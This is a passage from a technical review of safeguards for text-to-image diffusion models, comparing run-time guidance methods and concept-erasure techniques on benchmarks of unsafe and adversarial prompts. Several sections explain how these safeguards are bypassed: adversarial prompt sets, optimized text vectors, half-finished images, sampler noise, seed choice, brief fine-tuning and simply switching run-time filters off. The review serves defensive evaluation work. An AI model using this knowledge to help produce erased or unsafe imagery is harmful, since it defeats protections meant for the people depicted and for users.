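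*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that SLD's weak setting did worse than no defence. The share of fully explicit images rose from 51 to 73 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and from 64 to 73 per cent on MMA-Diffusion, another adversarial collection. Yu and Moon measured improvements of about 4 percentage points on the same two collections. The results may differ because of the software or how each study judged images, but the weak setting gave little or no protection against adversarial prompts in either study.

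Raising the strength damages ordinary pictures. In Yu and Moon's tests, the maximum setting raised the Fréchet distance on everyday captions from 19.4 to 33.9, a much larger increase than the original study found. A service that used one setting for everyone would degrade harmless requests and still let some unsafe ones through.

Part of the damage is hard to avoid with a single unsafe description. Suppose each direction has two numbers, one for "person" and one for "nudity". Training images of nudity almost always show a person, so a description of nudity has the direction (1, 1). A prompt for a woman at a bus stop has the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the unsafe direction leaves (0, −1), which removes the woman along with any nudity. For an explicit prompt at (1, 1), the result is (0, 0), which also removes the person.

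*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) identifies a similar problem. Most safeguards of this kind use a single description of unsafe content to determine what to avoid, how to detect it, how to correct for it and when to stop. The paper argues that this works when the unsafe content is explicit and separate, but becomes unreliable when it is mixed with things the user may legitimately want.

### Matching the strength to the prompt

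The simplest approach is to measure the risk before correcting the prompt's influence, as Yu and Moon's SP-Guard does over the first ten steps. For each unsafe concept, it calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's direction, ε_c − ε_∅, and the concept's corresponding direction, then averages it over those steps. The highest average is the risk score. A prompt that points away from every unsafe concept gets a score of 0 and no correction.

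SP-Guard then multiplies the correction by this score and by a factor of 4, which later drops to 1 to preserve fine detail. Its mask selects the tenth of latent values where the unsafe direction is largest, which is where the unsafe concept would change the picture most. This is closer to what SLD's mask was intended to do.

The table gives Yu and Moon's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns show the percentage of unsafe images, averaged over four classifiers.

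| Defence | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 78.5 | 67.3 | 19.4 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 25.8 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0 | 33.8 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2 | 25.5 | 48.6 | 20.8 |

SP-Guard is safer than SLD's maximum setting on only one of the three collections, so its main advantage is that it damages ordinary images far less. The paper's claim that the method guarantees safe images is wrong, since nearly half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced unsafe ones.

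A risk score from the first ten steps also can't reflect anything that happens later. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) instead adjusts the strength during the run. Han and Lee first trained a small network to estimate the risk directly from the clean estimate of the latent, so the picture doesn't have to be decoded each time. The training targets were scores from a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation service. Every five steps, a second network, the controller, uses this risk score and some simple statistics about the latent and the predicted noise to set a strength between 0 and 1.

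A latent value is corrected only if the prompt and the unsafe description change it in the same direction, and the correction is based on the smaller of the two changes. If the prompt changes a value by 0.3 and the unsafe description changes it by 0.5, the amount available for removal is 0.3. If the two changes have opposite signs, or if the unsafe description's change is below 0.05, the value is not corrected. The final correction is the available amount multiplied by the controller's strength and a fixed scaling factor.

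Han and Lee trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which it tried different strengths and received a numerical reward for good results. The reward went up when the risk fell during the run and when the finished picture was safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt. It went down for strong corrections and large departures from the original path. The image model's weights stayed fixed.

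On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a held-out sample of I2P prompts, the method reduced the share of inappropriate images from 41 to 21 per cent, though another table in the paper gives 19. SAFREE, an earlier defence that removes unsafe components from the text embedding, also reached 21 per cent. On adversarial versions of the prompts, the new method did somewhat better than SAFREE, with 17 per cent against 20. It also preserved image quality better, with a Fréchet distance of 15.8 against 17.1 for SAFREE and 14.4 for the undefended model. On Stable Diffusion 3.0, it equalled SAFREE at 23 per cent on the original prompts and did better on the adversarial ones, with 19 per cent against 23.

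The main result should be treated with some caution because the same detectors were used for the training reward and the test. Han and Lee repeated the evaluation with a classifier that was not used in training, and report that the improvement held. Their comparison with a constant strength of 0.5 is more informative about the value of adapting the strength. The constant version had a Fréchet distance of 17.2, and 76 per cent of the pictures in the worst batch a user should expect were inappropriate, compared with 68 per cent for the adaptive version.

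When the researchers disturbed a run partway through, the share of inappropriate images rose to 28 per cent if the disturbance came early and 48 per cent if it came late. A late disturbance leaves fewer steps to correct the picture.

### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

Decoupled Safety Control (DSC) can add a correction to an existing defence, either SLD or SAFREE. At each step, it estimates how strongly the current prediction points towards the unsafe content, how compatible a correction is with what the prompt should keep, and how much the two overlap. It then applies the full correction, applies it with part of the overlap with the harmless content removed, or adds nothing and leaves the step to the original defence. The added correction begins to fade out after 72 per cent of the steps.

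On MMA-Diffusion, adding DSC to SAFREE reduced the share of nude images from 60 to 17 per cent. When the researchers replaced one part of DSC at a time with SAFREE's normal behaviour, the share rose to between 39 and 49 per cent. Removing the control of strength and timing caused the largest increase.

Human judgments support the reduction in nudity. Five doctoral students rated 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had made them. They rated 13 per cent of the images from SAFREE with DSC unsafe, compared with 48 per cent of those from SAFREE with a rival add-on, Safety-Guided Flow.

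The benefit for other kinds of harm is less certain. On CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven unsafe categories, adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the automatic classifier's average from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent, but lowered the human ratings only from 13.0 to 10.7 per cent. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from how the classifier works.

Kil and colleagues take a different approach to the overlap. They divide each broad category into narrower families and pair each family with a safe counterpart. Violence, for instance, includes blood, weapon attacks and physical combat. The correction is then

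s·M·(d_safe − d_harm)

where d_harm and d_safe are the directions of the unsafe family and its counterpart, M is a mask and s sets the strength. In the toy example, a clothed person has the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the unsafe direction (1, 1) gives (0, −1), and adding this to the explicit prompt at (1, 1) leaves (1, 0). The person stays in the picture, because "person" is part of both directions and cancels out.

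The method starts intervening once the prompt's direction is similar enough to that of the broad category, and continues until the end of the run. The mask comes from attention inside the denoiser, which shows the regions that match each family. Text descriptions of the families help find explicit content, and example images help when a prompt relies on metaphor.

Kil and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 60 I2P prompts that scored worst in each of seven categories. A vision-language model, which can describe and judge pictures, sorted the images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and no longer relevant. Without a defence, 35 per cent of the images were safe or partly unsafe. The share was 74 per cent with the method they tested, 55 per cent with SAFREE and 40 per cent with SLD's maximum setting.

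The average combines very different results across categories. The method reached 98 per cent for sexual content but only 58 per cent for self-harm and 47 per cent for illegal activity. The judge's reliability also varied, with the judge agreeing with people on 93 per cent of the sexual images but only 70 per cent of the harassment images.

In one variation, steering from the first step, without waiting for signs of unsafe content, lowered the average from 74 to 64 per cent and made the pictures match their prompts less well. In another, merging the families into one direction per category lowered it to 68 per cent. Both results support the view that a single broad correction that is always active is the wrong approach.

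The method takes about 5.3 times as long per image as the undefended model at 50 steps. Someone also has to write the families and choose the settings, and the published results use separate settings for each category. On Stable Diffusion 3, the share of acceptable I2P images rose from 41 to 65 per cent, a smaller improvement than on version 1.4.

### How the methods compare

Three of these methods have results on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each pair of figures shows the share of unsafe images without and with the defence.

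| Method | How the study judged images | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Guard | Average of four classifiers | 79% → 25% | 67% → 49% |
| SLD with DSC | Nudity detector | 80% → 9% | 96% → 17% |
| SAFREE with DSC | Nudity detector | 80% → 3% | 96% → 17% |
| Example-based guidance | Vision-language model, fully unsafe only | 51% → 3% | 64% → 15% |

SP-Guard looks the weakest on MMA-Diffusion, and an indirect comparison supports this. Yu and Moon found that it did worse there than SLD's maximum setting, while Kil and colleagues found that example-based guidance did far better than that setting, scoring 15 per cent against 46 (lower is better).

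The table doesn't show whether DSC or example-based guidance works better. The undefended model's rate of unsafe images differs by about 30 percentage points between the two studies, which used different samplers and judges. SAFREE alone reduced unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 96 to 60 per cent in one study and from 64 to 20 per cent in the other. Kil and colleagues also count partly unsafe images as acceptable. If those counted as failures, example-based guidance would leave 33 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion images unsafe, down from 87 per cent.

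All three studies used existing prompt sets, so the figures don't measure how well the new defences would work against prompts designed to defeat them. Han and Lee's method isn't in the table because they used different prompts and a different base model, but they did test attacks aimed at their own detector and controller, and the highest rate of inappropriate images was 35 per cent.

### Fewer steps and built-in guidance

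The main results for these methods come from runs of 28 or 50 steps. Many newer models are distilled, meaning they were trained to reproduce the output of a slower model. Distillation can reduce the number of steps, build guidance into the network, or both, and each change makes safety guidance harder to apply.

Few steps leave little time to measure a risk and respond to it. A four-step run is too short for SP-Guard's assessment and would end before the first scheduled intervention of Han and Lee's controller. SLD's warm-up would have to shrink to one step, which is already a quarter of the run. The remaining corrections must then be large, with few later steps to repair any damage they cause.

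A moderate reduction in steps seems manageable. Kil and colleagues ran their method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 10 steps and found that it matched or beat the other run-time defences with 50, in less than a third of the time. But they used an ordinary model with a faster sampling schedule, and a model trained to finish in four steps may respond differently.

An ordinary model calculates ε_∅ and ε_c separately, but a guidance-distilled model learns to produce the combination ε_∅ + w·(ε_c − ε_∅) in one evaluation, so a normal run no longer provides the separate predictions that SLD needs. FLUX.1-dev works this way, with the guidance weight w as an extra input.

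A safeguard can try to recover them by also running the network with the null prompt and the unsafe description. If the distilled network handles both inputs correctly, the difference between their outputs is w·(ε_S − ε_∅), which is the unsafe direction already multiplied by the guidance weight. A correction tuned for an ordinary model would then be too strong. Kil and colleagues used strengths between 0.75 and 3 for FLUX.1-dev and between 7.5 and 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

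A safety prediction would also add relatively more computation to a guidance-distilled model. It would raise the number of evaluations per step from one to three, compared with two to three for an ordinary model, and so cancel much of the saving that distillation was meant to provide. A developer could in principle include the safety term in the slower model's predictions before distillation, so that the faster model learned the corrected output. The protection would then be part of the weights and need no extra computation at run time, but changing the safety description would require retraining the model.

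SLD, SP-Guard, DSC and the other run-time corrections are not part of the weights, so anyone running a downloaded model can switch them off. Schramowski and colleagues saw something similar with Stable Diffusion's image filter in 2022. On Lexica, a site that had recently added image generation, they tried examples they knew the filter would withhold, and the site produced them apparently without restriction.

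## Removing a concept from the denoiser

Concept erasure changes the denoiser's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a real person's face or an artist's style. The program needs the denoiser to make a picture, so a user can't simply leave this protection out.

Developers can mean three things by removing a concept. The weakest aim is to stop the concept's name from producing it, so that a model with "church" erased draws something else when a user asks for a church. A stronger aim is to stop any prompt from producing it, including paraphrases and inputs optimized for the purpose. The strongest is to remove the ability altogether, so that no supplied picture, change of sampler or short retraining brings the concept back. Loss of ability is a matter of degree, since anyone with enough pictures and computing power can teach a model almost anything. A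 fair test compares the erased model with one that never learned the concept. If the erased model learns it much faster, the erasure was probably incomplete.

### Training a model against its own predictions

Many erasure methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They start from the distribution of images that they want the new model to have:

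p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c|x)^η

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of producing image x, p(c|x) is the probability that the image fits the description c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The better an image fits the description, the less often the new model should produce it.

By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) = p(x|c)·p(c)/p(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image removes p(c), which is the same for every image, and leaves

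∇log p_new(x) = ∇log p(x) − η·(∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x))

At each noise level, an ideal noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, so the prediction to aim for is

ε_target = ε_∅ − η·(ε_c − ε_∅)

This is the guidance formula with a weight of −η. If it were applied at run time, it would be another correction that a user could switch off, so ESD trains the network to make this prediction by itself whenever the prompt is c.

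The training uses two copies of the denoiser and updates only one, keeping the other frozen. The trained copy partly denoises an image for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with c and once with the null prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. The program then adjusts the trained copy to reduce the squared difference between its prediction for c and the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per concept. They needed only the concept's name and no training pictures, because the frozen copy's predictions supply the training signal.

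ESD has two versions, which train different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It suits artists' styles, because it removes a style when the prompt names the artist and mostly leaves similar styles alone. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw a concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, since many prompts that lead to nude pictures contain no explicit word.

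They generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data, and 134 from version 1.4 after ESD-u. Raising η removed more nudity but did more damage to the model's other outputs. "Object accuracy" in the table is how often a classifier recognized everyday objects in the model's pictures.

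| η | Nudity removed | Loss of object accuracy | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | – | 14.5 |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not given |

The Fréchet distance is slightly better at η = 1, but probably not because the model draws better. The captions for that test come from a collection without nudity, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, so a model that avoids nudity matches the collection more closely.

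Erasing whole objects worked less evenly. Across ten object classes, the classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing "French horn" reduced its recognition to 0.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on the other classes by 26 percentage points. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognized churches in 54 per cent of the pictures. In some cases the model removed only a distinctive part, such as the cross, and still drew the building.

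For artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Real works scored 3.85 on average and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. ESD-x lowered the imitations' score to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt. These are good results for prompts that name the concept. The paper also claims that users cannot get around the erasure even if they have the weights, but the formula gives reason to doubt this.

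### What the null prompt still produces

In the two-group example, 10 per cent of the images are disallowed, and a prompt raises that share to 30 per cent by multiplying the odds by 3.9. Erasure with η = 1 divides the odds by 3.9 instead. They go from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 35, so the erased prompt yields 2.8 per cent disallowed images. (An exact deterministic sampler would give about 2 per cent, because it doesn't follow the odds formula perfectly.)

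The null prompt still produces the concept 10 per cent of the time, because ESD uses its prediction as the fixed reference for building the target, and the loss has no term that would change it. A different phrase that produces the concept 30 per cent of the time also keeps that share, unless the training happens to affect it. ESD in its ideal form therefore meets only the modest aim of stopping the name from producing the concept, and the model can still draw it in response to other prompts.

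In a real network every prompt uses the same weights, so a change made for one prompt affects others. ESD-u depends on this spillover, which let it remove nudity from pictures whose prompts never mentioned nudity. The ideal version would not do this. The spillover also damages harmless concepts, and the loss has no separate term to keep the useful effects and prevent the harmful ones.

Ordinary guidance makes the erasure look more thorough than it is. The sampler multiplies the difference between the erased prediction and the null prediction by the guidance weight, so at w = 7.5 the total weight on the original direction is −7.5. By the odds formula, the share for the erased prompt falls to about 4 in a million. A developer who tests the erased word with normal settings will see almost no images of the concept, although the model's ability to draw it has not changed.

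### Editing attention weights in one calculation

ESD takes many training steps per concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does the job in a single calculation that takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use the fact that a cross-attention layer computes its keys and values by multiplying each word's vector e by a matrix W. To erase a word, they look for a new matrix that gives it the keys and values of some harmless replacement e*, and leaves a list of protected words alone:

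minimize Σ_erase ‖W·e_i − W_old·e_i*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W·e_j − W_old·e_j‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

W = (Σ_erase W_old·e_i*·e_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old·e_j·e_jᵀ) · (Σ_erase e_i·e_iᵀ + Σ_keep e_j·e_jᵀ)⁻¹

For an artist's style, the replacement might be the word "art". For nudity it is the null prompt.

A small example shows how the edit can go wrong. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and the matrix turns them into one value, the amount of bare skin the word adds to the picture. The old matrix is (1, 0), and the edit should reduce the value for "nude" to 0.

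| Word | Vector | Before | After, protecting "swimmer" | After, protecting "swimmer" and "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nude | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| swimmer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| garden | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

With only "swimmer" protected, the formula meets both conditions exactly, but "garden" now adds bare skin. Protecting "garden" as well puts three conditions on a matrix with two adjustable numbers. The result is a compromise in which the erasure is incomplete, "swimmer" adds only half the bare skin it should, and "garden" still adds some.

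Real text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room, although it eventually runs out too. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them from the model and protected the rest.

| Artists erased | Text match | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 31.4 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
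| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Erasing up to about 100 artists leaves the pictures as good as before. Erasing 500 makes the model practically useless, even though the edit is meant to preserve the other 500. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method, EMCID, which combines a similar calculation with some training and handles more than 1,000 edits at once. MACE, which handles up to 100, trains a small set of extra weights for each concept and then merges them by formula. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says that this takes a lot of computation and that MACE can't be applied to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it.

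UCE is gentle but weak on unsafe content. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) found that, on prompts for such content, 65 per cent of a model's output was unsafe before erasure, 34 per cent after ESD and 60 per cent after UCE. One possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that UCE sends the concept only as far as the null prompt, while ESD sends it past the null prompt to the other side. In the two-group example, UCE leaves a share of 10 per cent at any guidance weight, because guidance has no difference left to amplify. UCE also edits only the words on its list, and a prompt that describes a violent scene has many other words that steer the model toward violence.

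### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt steers the model toward other content, but the model remains about as likely as before to draw the concept without a prompt. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model as before, but the model becomes less likely overall to draw the concept.

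The two-group example can separate them. The table gives the share of disallowed images, using the odds formula, which exaggerates the effect of guidance.

| Model | Null prompt | Concept's prompt, no guidance | Concept's prompt, w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| Avoidance, ESD with η = 1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.0004% |
| Destruction, overall share cut to 1% | 1% | 3.75% | 99.6% |
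| Destruction, overall share cut to one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

Without guidance, avoidance and a tenfold reduction in the concept's overall share give similar results for the concept's prompt, so testing with that prompt can't distinguish them. With guidance, the reduction to 1 per cent hardly helps, because guidance multiplies whatever remains. Destruction therefore has to be nearly complete before an ordinary prompt stops producing the concept. This may be one reason why most methods end up with avoidance, which passes the usual test much more easily.

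Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artistic styles, and generated over 100,000 images. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they included the following:

- Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training, so that the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original.
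- RECE repeats a calculation like UCE's on text vectors that still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

The researchers looked for traces of the concept in the erased model. They optimized text inputs to bring it back, and they gave the model visual context, either a picture of the concept with the middle cut out or a half-finished image from the original model. They also added extra noise during sampling and used a separate classifier to steer the latent towards the concept. Finally, they tracked what the model drew instead of the concept as the erasure became stronger.

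The table shows how often, in per cent, an image classifier recognized the erased object. The last column shows the accuracy on objects the researchers had not erased, where higher is better.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimized text vectors | After 5 of 50 steps by the original model | After 10 of 50 steps | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
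| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods pass the test with a plain prompt, but the other tests split them into two groups. Models edited with UCE, RECE or ESD readily finish a picture of the concept that another model has begun, which is possible only if the edited model retains information about what the concept looks like. Models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector mostly don't, and they are also much worse at drawing other objects. No method in the table removes the concept thoroughly while doing little damage to the model.

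The results for half-finished images are particularly informative because they involve no optimized input or retraining. The experiments on critical windows showed that five steps are enough to settle much of a picture's layout, and from there an erased model only has to produce the most likely continuation. Results from optimized text vectors are harder to interpret, because a vector adjusted many times to produce pictures of churches could itself carry some information about churches. Success with such a vector therefore doesn't prove that the model kept everything it had learned about churches.

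The test with cut-out pictures gave the highest figures. The classifier recognized the object in 62 to 69 per cent of the pictures completed by the erased models, compared with 78 per cent for the original model. These figures probably overstate how much of the concept the erased models retain, since much of the object may have been visible around the hole. Lu and colleagues also scored the filled-in region alone for its similarity to the concept. The original model scored 29.5 and the erased models scored clearly lower, from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, but the scale has no obvious threshold below which a concept counts as erased.

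Randomness in the sampler can also bring back an erased concept. With a deterministic sampler, models edited with ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE seldom produced the erased object. With the usual random sampler, the classifier detected it in 13, 20 and 17 per cent of images respectively, and extra noise raised these figures to 28, 31 and 22 per cent. The extra-noise figures use the best of 24 attempts per prompt, so some of the increase may come from the larger number of attempts. The increase from switching to an ordinary random sampler deserves more attention, since many users would use one without trying to get around the erasure.

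The images that replaced the concept fit the same division. Pictures of the concept degraded gradually as gradient ascent and the task vector got stronger. With ESD, the change was more abrupt and the replacements were more varied, as expected if the prompt now leads towards the model's general output.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques avoid a concept instead of removing it. Their evidence is strong for the objects they tested and for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did not test nudity or violence, which have less definite boundaries than a church or a garbage truck. The distinction between avoiding and removing a concept is also not absolute. STEREO resists optimized text about as well as the task vector does, but when the original model runs the first ten denoising steps, STEREO draws the concept more than three times as often as the task vector does.

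### Training against adversarial inputs

One defense against optimized inputs is to train on them. Adversarially trained erasure alternates between searching for an input that still makes the current model produce the concept and training the model to erase the concept for that input too. After enough rounds, finding another such input should be difficult. This method aims at the second goal, that no prompt produces the concept, but doesn't directly require the model to lose the ability to produce it.

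*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two such methods that extend ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Each adds a term that penalizes differences from the original model on a list of concepts to keep:

L = L_erase(adversarial inputs) + λ·L_keep(retained concepts)

Without the second term, training against more and more inputs would gradually change how the model responds to all similar inputs. Receler also restricts the change to the parts of the image where the concept would appear.

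The protection is real, but it degrades the model's other images. In Ahn and Jung's tests, AdvUnlearn stopped far more optimized inputs than ESD but made ordinary pictures slightly worse. Lu and colleagues' results for STEREO show a similar tradeoff. Compared with ESD-u, it cut the success rate of optimized text vectors from 32 to 6 per cent but lowered accuracy on other objects from 70 to 53 per cent.

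RECE lowered accuracy on other objects by only 3 points compared with UCE. It reduced the success rate of one method of finding adversarial prompts from 27 to 7 per cent, but optimized text vectors still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. A freely adjusted vector can reach any point in the embedding space, including points that discrete words cannot.

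It is less clear whether adversarial training must damage related concepts. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* includes a "pinpoint-ness" score, which measures how well a method preserves concepts close to the target.

| Method | Unsafe content remaining | Pinpoint-ness |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 65% | 0.59 |
| UCE | 60% | 0.55 |
| ESD | 34% | 0.13 |
| Receler | 27% | 0.31 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34% | 0.53 |

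Receler removes more than ESD and also spares more of the neighbouring concepts, presumably because of its extra terms. A developer can therefore reduce the damage by choosing the right things to protect, though Receler still loses about half of the original score. Safe Latent Diffusion, in the last row, leaves the weights alone, yet it removes as much unsafe content as ESD and does far less damage to neighbouring concepts, which weakens the case for erasure as a whole. By these measures, it is a better choice than ESD on a hosted service, where users can't switch it off.

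AdvUnlearn tried erasing in different layers and found that changing the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts best. But this leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the version most robust to adversarial prompts has the same weakness as DES when the model is downloaded, which is the setting erasure was invented for.

Red-team tests have generally found that erasing a concept from a model works against basic text prompts but often fails against other inputs. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reported failure rates above 90 per cent in some tests where the tester had full access to the model.

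### Why transformers need different methods

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, and erasure methods don't carry over easily to rectified-flow transformers. The difference in the prediction target is the least serious obstacle. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a paper on offensive writing inside generated pictures, calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a sampler for flow matching, the family of methods to which rectified flow belongs. This goes too far. ESD's target is a linear combination of predictions, so it has an exact counterpart for velocities, which *Haste Makes Waste?* writes down:

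v_target = v_∅ − η·(v_c − v_∅)

Software written for one kind of model may fail on the other, but the mathematics works for both.

A loss on velocities gives the early steps of generation far more weight relative to the late ones than a loss on noise would. For the same noisy input, rectified flow's noise prediction is ε = x_t + (1−t)·v, so an error in the velocity causes an error only (1−t) times as large in the noise. At t = 0.9, near the start of generation, the squared error in the noise is one hundredth of the squared error in the velocity. In the comparison of step ranges for Stable Diffusion 1.4, restricting ESD to the first 70 per cent of the steps ruined ordinary pictures. Using ESD's loss on a flow model without adjusting the weights of the steps might cause similar damage, though this prediction from the formulas needs testing.

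Attention is a bigger obstacle. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding, so one vector per word is enough to calculate the edit for all layers. In a transformer with joint attention, this is true only of the first block, because the text vectors in later blocks depend on the image and the denoising step. An editor could average the vectors over many runs, but the solution would then be exact only for the average. Editing the attention matrices also leaves the pooled summary of the prompt unchanged.

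ESD has two versions, one that trains a U-Net's cross-attention layers, which handle the prompt, and one that trains the remaining layers, which handle the picture. This division is no longer clear in a joint transformer, which has separate matrices for text and image but combines information from both kinds of token in every attention step. Training only the text matrices also changes how the picture forms, and training the image matrices changes the text vectors in the next block.

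*Haste Makes Waste?* examines two models with built-in guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell. ESD needs the difference between the ordinary predictions with and without the prompt, but in these models that difference is already multiplied by roughly the guidance weight w.

The larger size need not be harmful in itself. Sampling multiplies an ordinary erased model's correction by w, so the two models would end up with the same correction if the fast model had learned guidance perfectly. A wrong direction would be worse, because training would push the model away from something other than the concept. *Haste Makes Waste?* proposes that distillation distorts the direction as well as the size. This is plausible because a fast model has little need for accurate null-prompt predictions, which are one of the two terms in ESD's difference. ESD also usually runs for only 100 to 200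 updates, during which the target stays close to the frozen model's predictions, so training has no good way to correct a faulty direction.

Some newer methods don't use a fixed target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow models as reward optimization, in which training favours outputs that score well. It doesn't need to derive the right direction from the model's own predictions, but the erasure then depends on how good the reward is. If the reward came from a nudity detector, training would not remove the kinds of nudity the detector misses.

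Results on transformers are encouraging but inconclusive. Carter's TRACE and Ahn and Jung's retrained text encoders both worked on FLUX models, although the encoders gave weaker protection there than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lu and colleagues ran their tests for avoidance and destruction only on the older U-Net, so the tests don't show which of the two a transformer method achieves.

### Whether the concept returns with further training

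Users of downloaded models often continue training them, usually to add a style or a character. Erasure would have to survive this further training to meet its most ambitious aim. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested leading erasure methods and found that minor changes to the weights often brought erased concepts back. *M-ErasureBench* cites a study by George and colleagues that also found that erased concepts returned after fine-tuning on a few samples.

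Avoidance makes this outcome likely. If the model can still draw the concept, further training only has to reconnect the prompt to the picture, which is much easier than learning the picture from nothing. In the two-group example, the disallowed group still makes up 10 per cent of the null prompt's output, so the model doesn't need to relearn how to draw those images.

Destroying a concept should make it return more slowly, but the evidence so far doesn't show by how much. To measure this, researchers would have to give the same further training to the erased model and to one trained without the concept from the beginning, then compare the two. A model trained only on filtered images is still an imperfect reference, because *No Safe Dose* found that further training can make such a model less safe too. A developer who releases weights after erasing a concept should therefore retest the model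 after the kinds of harmless fine-tuning its users are likely to do.

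## The random starting noise as an input

An erased concept can return without any retraining, and even without a change of prompt, if the run starts from different noise. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the finished image is a function of the starting noise and the conditioning:

image = G(x_T, c)

Here G stands for the whole run, with the weights and the sampler's settings held fixed. The starting noise x_T is as much an input as the prompt, although in ordinary use the program picks the seed that determines it. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the seed normally determines that noise too.

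In the two-group example, an exact deterministic sampler preserves the order of the numbers, so the disallowed image always comes from starting numbers above a cut-off that the prompt determines.

| Conditioning | Disallowed share | Starting numbers that lead to the disallowed image |
|---|---|---|
| Null prompt | 10% | above 1.28 |
| Prompt that raises the share to 30 per cent | 30% | above 0.52 |
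| The same prompt at w = 7.5 | about 93% | above about −1.5 |
| The same prompt after ESD with η = 1, no guidance | about 2% | above about 2.05 |

A starting number of 1.0 gives an allowed image with the null prompt and a disallowed one with the second prompt, so a service couldn't use the same list of safe seeds for every prompt. Erasure raises the cut-off from 0.52 to about 2.05, but numbers above that still give the disallowed image. A developer who tried the erased prompt with one seed would see an allowed image 98 per cent of the time. With 20 seeds, the chance of at least one disallowed image would be 33 per cent.

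### One seed against twenty

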